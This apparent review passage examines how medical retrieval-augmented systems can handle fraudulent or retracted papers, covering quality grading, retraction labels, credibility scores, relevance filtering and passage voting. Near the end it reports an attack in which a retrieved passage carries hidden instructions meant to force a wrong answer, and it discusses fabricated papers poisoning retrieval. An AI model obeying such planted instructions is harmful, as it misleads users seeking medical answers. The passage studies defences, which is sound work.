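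A system that admits it has no answer is safer than one that gives a confident false answer, because the user knows to look elsewhere. But a system restricted to guidelines would lack answers where doctors most need help. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested models on clinical questions that guidelines do not cover. GPT-5.2 scored 56 without documents, 77 with one retrieved report and 81 with three. Eight other models gained 18 to 26 points from a single report. A guideline-only system would lose all of these gains, although one fabricated report could also decide the answer to such questions.

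Guidelines also take time to write, so a collection built from them lags behind new research. For long COVID, *Demo* (2025) compares six collections, including the 110 references cited in one guideline, all of PubMed, and a web search instructed to return only peer-reviewed papers. Adding a guideline's references restores much of the detail that the guideline leaves out. But the references are all older than the guideline, so they don't make the collection more current, and they can add a retracted trial.

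Limiting a database to prestigious journals or to certain fields is a weaker form of exclusion. Suspected paper-mill articles appear even in the most-cited journals, and OpenEvidence, which covers only medical literature, handled few retracted papers correctly in the Graz audit.

### How much a quality rule removes

A curator could instead judge papers one at a time. Vowels and Cummins (2026) used language models to assess 4,347 medical papers, 3,913 of them reports of randomised trials. Their system, Kurate, gathers each paper's registration and protocol and scores eight features, such as sample size, selective reporting and funding. It then accepts or rejects the paper as evidence.

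Kurate accepted 225 papers (5%) outright and another 1,835 (42%) with a flag that recommends caution or a manual check. It excluded the remaining 2,287 (53%). The excluded papers included 72 of the 280 with an A grade, because one serious fault, such as unreliable randomisation, can rule a paper out whatever its grade.

Such a rule penalizes older research. Kurate gave a grade of C or better to 71% of papers from 2020 onward, but to only 4% of those from before 2000. Vowels and Cummins think the spread of public registrations and protocols may explain part of this gap. A genuine trial from 1995 can lose marks for lacking documents that few trials had at the time.

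The rule is also a poor test for fabrication, because someone who invents a trial can register it in advance, claim a large sample and report exactly the outcomes in the protocol. Kurate looks up retractions and PubPeer comments, but it does not check whether the reported averages are arithmetically possible, which is one of the few tests that could expose an invented trial from its text alone.

### Excluding a paper without deleting it

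Kurate keeps the papers it excludes in its collection but does not use them to support answers. This is better than deleting them, especially if they have been retracted.

If a curator deletes a retracted study and its retraction notice, a model asked whether the study is still valid has to answer from memory, which Thelwall found unreliable even for well-known retractions. A database that keeps the record can supply the notice and the reason for the retraction. The software can recognise such questions by the title, author or DOI in them, and leave the paper out of the search results for other questions.

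Keeping the record matters for honest authors too. When fraud is rare, most of the papers a detector flags can be sound. If a curator deletes a sound paper, readers can't see that it is missing, and its author will probably never learn that a medical chatbot isn't using it. Keeping the record lets the curator reverse the mistake quickly.

### Labels: a test on European law

Labelling leaves the document in the database and tells the model what is wrong with it. The clearest evidence that this can work comes from Gracia's study of European Union law. He took 59 passages with official corrections and showed five models the original and corrected versions side by side, marked A and B. He asked the models to choose the version that was correct and applied, and presented each pair in both orders.

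| What the models saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
| The passages and the name of the act | 53.4% |
| The same, with dates and correction labels | 92.9% |

Without labels, the models performed close to chance. The four larger ones mostly picked whichever version came second, and they chose the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. With labels, they chose the same version in both orders for 235 of the 236 pairs, and they picked the corrected text 99% to 100% of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, picked it 65% of the time.

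The labels also helped overcome errors in the models' memory. Gracia had earlier asked the models about the same passages without showing them any text. When a model had given the erroneous version in that earlier test, it later chose the corrected one in 91% of cases with labels and 48% without.

This was an easy case, as Gracia acknowledges. The prompt stated that one version came from a correction, and the label identified which, so the models could pick the right version without judging any evidence. A correction to a law also supplies the right text alongside the wrong one, whereas a retraction usually removes a finding without replacing it. The model must then find other evidence or answer that there is none.

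A RAG system makes the task harder in other ways. Only one passage in ten may carry a label, and the user asks about a treatment without mentioning corrections. The model may also leave the label out of its answer, as chatbots did with the retraction stamps in Tay's test. Retractions also vary in meaning, so a label that gives the reason and date would be more useful than the word "retracted" alone.

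Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with scientific papers. This would mean placing one retracted paper among several sound ones, asking a model an ordinary medical question, and comparing its answers with and without a label on the retracted paper. Until someone does this, Gracia's result is good evidence that current models can use a plain label, but weak evidence that they will do so unprompted.

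Labels also have an inherent limit, because a curator can only label problems that somebody has found. A curator can at most mark an uncaught fraudulent paper as suspect, and publicly marking a paper that way may damage its authors almost as much as excluding it.

### Giving the model a credibility score

A score can express a degree of doubt that a label can't. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) calls this approach credibility-aware generation. Each retrieved document d comes with a credibility level c, so the answer to a question x is

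y = LM([x, {[cᵢ, dᵢ]}])

where LM is the language model and the braces hold all the retrieved pairs. Training then teaches the model to rely less on documents with low levels. *CrAM* (2024) describes a method that adjusts the model's attention, the internal weighting that determines how strongly each part of the prompt affects the next word.

Both methods need somebody to supply the scores, which is the difficult part. In *CrAM*, the score is the probability that a document contains no misinformation. A fraud detector could provide a rough estimate, but a well-calibrated estimate would often lower a flagged paper's score only modestly. In the earlier example, where 2% of papers are fraudulent and the detector's precision is 27%, a flagged paper would still score about 0.73.

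Some systems avoid this problem by scoring the type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed value:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

The value λ is 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages and 0.30 for AI-generated text. On ten health questions and 120 documents, using these values raised the average number of relevant documents in the top five from 2.4 to 3.6. The average number of planted false documents in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4, even though all of them carried low-scoring labels, and it rose for two of the ten questions.

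A fraudulent journal article would score even higher under this formula. With a similarity of 0.80, it scores 0.76, while an accurate government page with the same similarity scores 0.72. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that false documents with misleading source labels were harder to suppress. A paper-mill article is correctly labelled as a journal article, which is the highest-rated type of source.

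*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives each PubMed article one to seven points for its publication type and extra credit for being recent, then has a language model assess its methods. The largest reported gain in accuracy was 11.4 percentage points, for a small model that answered 44.0% of medical examination questions correctly with the selected articles and 32.6% with an arbitrary selection. Without any articles it scored 38.7%, so the gain over not using retrieval was 5.3 points. For three other models this gain was 2.4 to 4 points, and with 300 questions, differences that small could be chance. The experiment did not include fraudulent papers.

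A score can also measure something narrower than it appears to. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, had software extract individual facts from Chinese diabetes guidelines. Each fact t received the score

Q(t) = λ · SchemaConf(t) + (1 − λ) · EvidScore(t)

SchemaConf measures whether the fact has a valid form, EvidScore measures how well the source passages and other checks support it, and λ sets the balance between them. The system used the scores to choose facts and to tell the model how cautious to be. The share of conflicting answers fell from 16.3% to 2.7%. But the score measures how reliably the software read the guideline, so an error extracted faithfully from a guideline based on a fabricated trial would still get the top score.

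### Can the model set the scores itself?

Current models are poor at this when they have several sources in front of them. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a message thread in which four sources disagreed on a number, such as the prevalence of a disease. The model had to give its own estimate. One source described its methods and gave statistics that were either valid or impossible, for example a margin of error far too small for the sample. The researchers measured that source's influence as

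SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the source's figure and c is the average of the others. A result of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it followed the source.

When the source disagreed with the other three, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 if the source's statistics were valid and 0.67 if they were impossible. Yet when the model reviewed the claims individually, it always identified the impossible margin of error. Models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the numbers looked suspicious, but the models still relied on them.

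Prompts helped some models more than others. One prompt gave a checklist of the exact faults to look for, which the builder of a real system would not know in advance. With it, the influence of impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 fell to 0.28, but that of valid ones also fell, to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley describe the effect as blanket scepticism. That slightly overstates it for Opus and for GPT-5.4, whose trust fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones. The other four models became little or no better at telling the two apart, and three of them did not become noticeably more sceptical of the impossible statistics.

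A prompt that makes a model doubt everything also reduces its trust in valid statistics. In a database where 98% of papers are sound, the model would mostly be doubting honest research. Running statistical checks on each paper separately, before anyone asks a question, and storing the results is safer.

Training can correct some specific biases. Schuster and colleagues had found that models favour repeated claims over claims from better sources. They trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt repeated a table. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by about 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference for institutional sources. The method would help against a fraudulent paper that fills several of the retrieved passages, but it doesn't improve the model's ranking of sources.

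### Filtering out irrelevant passages

Evidence filtering gives some passages a weight of zero. Kim and colleagues used their experts' relevance judgements to train a filter that removes irrelevant passages. They also tried a second search that uses the model's first response as the query.

Together, the two changes raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 12 points on one set of medical questions, from 52.8% to 64.8%, and by 8.2 points on a harder set. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets but did not improve on three others, where it already did well. Filtering alone was less dependable. With 16 passages, it raised Llama's score on a licensing-exam set from 66% to 72%, but with one passage, it lowered GPT-4o's score on another set from 78.2% to 74.2%.

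A relevance filter does not test whether a passage is true. The experts could compare each passage with the correct answer, but the filter has no correct answer to use when a user asks a new question. A fabricated abstract that states its result plainly looks highly relevant, and filtering can even make it more prominent. If one of 16 passages is false and the filter keeps only the four that address the question, including the false one, that passage's share of the evidence rises from a sixteenth to a quarter. The second search could add to the problem, because a first response that repeats the false claim will tend to retrieve more documents that agree with it.

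### Letting the passages vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced another defence, a system called RobustRAG. The model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages, so a false passage can spoil only its own group's answer. The software then combines the answers.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, combine the answers by weighted voting. Applied to passages, their rule is

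score(a) = Σ wᵢ, over the passages i that support answer a

and the answer with the highest score wins. Take ten passages of equal weight, two of them false. If the eight sound ones all support the right answer, it wins by 8 to 2.

That margin is optimistic, because many passages on the right subject do not answer the question. If six of the eight sound passages do not answer it, the vote is tied at 2 to 2. The software should also count papers rather than passages, because otherwise a fraudulent paper split into six passages gets six votes.

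Voting makes answers worse when every document is trustworthy, because each answer uses only part of the evidence. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *ReliabilityRAG* and proposed a method that reduces it. Their method also has the model answer from each passage separately, but a second model then finds pairs of answers that contradict each other. The method keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked passages if there is a tie, and the model gives a final answer from that set. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages. In the attack, the top passage contained instructions meant to force a wrong answer.

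| Method | Short questions, clean | Short questions, attacked | Biographies, clean | Biographies, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passages together | 66.6 | 31.2 | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| RobustRAG, combining keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| Largest consistent set | 66.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 | 77.9 |

The score for short questions is the percentage answered correctly, and the score for biographies is a quality rating out of 100. RobustRAG lost 6 points on clean short questions and 20 on clean biographies, because its keyword vote discards most of a long answer. The newer method lost about one point on each. Hidden instructions are a cruder attack than a fabricated study, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends with passages that were simply false.

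Consulting every source also takes more computing. With ten sources, Hwang and colleagues' system processed 6,272 tokens (pieces of words) per question when it consulted them all. Stopping after four reliable sources with relevant documents cut this to 4,251 but lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 72.7%.

### When most of the passages are false

Voting fails if most of the passages are false. Shen and colleagues prove that their method is very likely to remove every false passage if there are many passages, at most a fifth of them are false and the contradiction detector makes few errors. But if six of ten passages on a topic repeat a paper mill's finding, those six are the largest consistent set, even with a perfect detector. The method would discard the four sound passages before the final answer, leaving the model less able to detect the disagreement than in ordinary RAG. The system of Sun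 and colleagues has a similar weakness. It drops articles that add a lot to the disagreement unless they score well for reliability, so in this case it could drop the sound ones.

Weights can reverse the result only if they separate false papers from sound ones. The table uses the same ten passages and assumes that a detector flags all six false ones and none of the others.

| How each passage counts | Right answer (4 passages) | Wrong answer (6 passages) |
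|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.95 for any journal article | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.73 if flagged | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.17 if flagged | 3.9 | 1.0 |

If 2% of papers in a literature are fraudulent, a flagged paper gets the weight of 0.73 calculated above, and the wrong answer still outweighs the right one. If the curator knows that 22% of papers on this topic are fraudulent, the same flag is far more likely to be correct, and the weight falls to 0.17, which is low enough for the right answer to outweigh the wrong one. Estimates of fraud by topic are therefore more useful for weighting than one figure for all of biomedicine. However, they also increase the penalty for honest researchers in high-fraud fields when the detector wrongly flags their papers.

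Hwang and colleagues estimate weights without a detector, by checking how often each source agrees with the winning answer on a set of test questions. They convert the share of agreement r into a weight:

w = N·r − 1

where N is the number of sources. This worked well for news. For one politician, the estimated reliability was 0.175, close to the 0.165 that fact-checkers' verdicts implied.

In a field with many fabricated sources, the same calculation can give false sources more weight than correct ones. Suppose six of ten sources always give the same false answer and four always give the right one. The false answer wins the first vote by 6 to 4. The six false sources agree with the winning answer every time, so each gets a weight of 10 × 1 − 1 = 9. The four correct sources never agree with it, so each gets 10 × 0 − 1 = −1. In the next round the false answer wins by 54 to −4. Real sources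 would rarely be so uniform, and checking them on many topics would help. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics are difficult because there are few other sources to check against.

### Who sets the scores, and who can challenge them?

The builders of a system are the obvious people to score its sources, because they know what its users ask, but their rankings are judgements, as some acknowledge. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* states that its three tiers are not a validated grading system. It also stores the type of source, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation separately. This is sensible because a guideline can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, which a single score would hide.

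Publishers and indexes could also supply scores, but they have reputations and income at stake. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but they argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context, because outside interests can capture an institution and marginalised people can know better than an official body.

Software such as Kurate can score far more papers than people can, but nobody has tested its grades against expert judgement. Vowels and Cummins did test the information it extracts, which matched the experts' reading for 91% of items in trial protocols and 79% in published results. They say that people should make the final decision and that some of the grading rules are subjective.

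Any scoring system should copy one feature of Kurate, which links each judgement to the passage behind it so that an author can dispute a specific point. For example, Kurate gave SPRINT, an influential trial of blood pressure targets, 0.83 out of 1 for transparent reporting, partly because it could not fully extract how the researchers had handled missing data. That may be a fault in the software, and one of the researchers could settle the matter by pointing to the right page.

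Under a fair procedure, the database's operator would notify the authors before excluding a paper that no journal has retracted, give them the evidence, and have someone who did not set the paper's score consider their reply and decide the dispute. The paper could stay in the database with a lower weight in the meantime. An author accused of inventing data can answer with patient records or laboratory files, which an honest team will usually have, at least for recent work.

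The workload would be manageable for a moderate collection. If authors contested one in ten of Kurate's 2,287 exclusions, and two people each spent 45 minutes on every case, as in Wilkinson and colleagues' trial assessments, the reviews would take about 340 hours of work. For a collection the size of PubMed, the reviews would be too much work for any single builder. Several systems could share one public list of decisions, with reasons and dates, but a mistake on that list would remove a legitimate paper from all of them.
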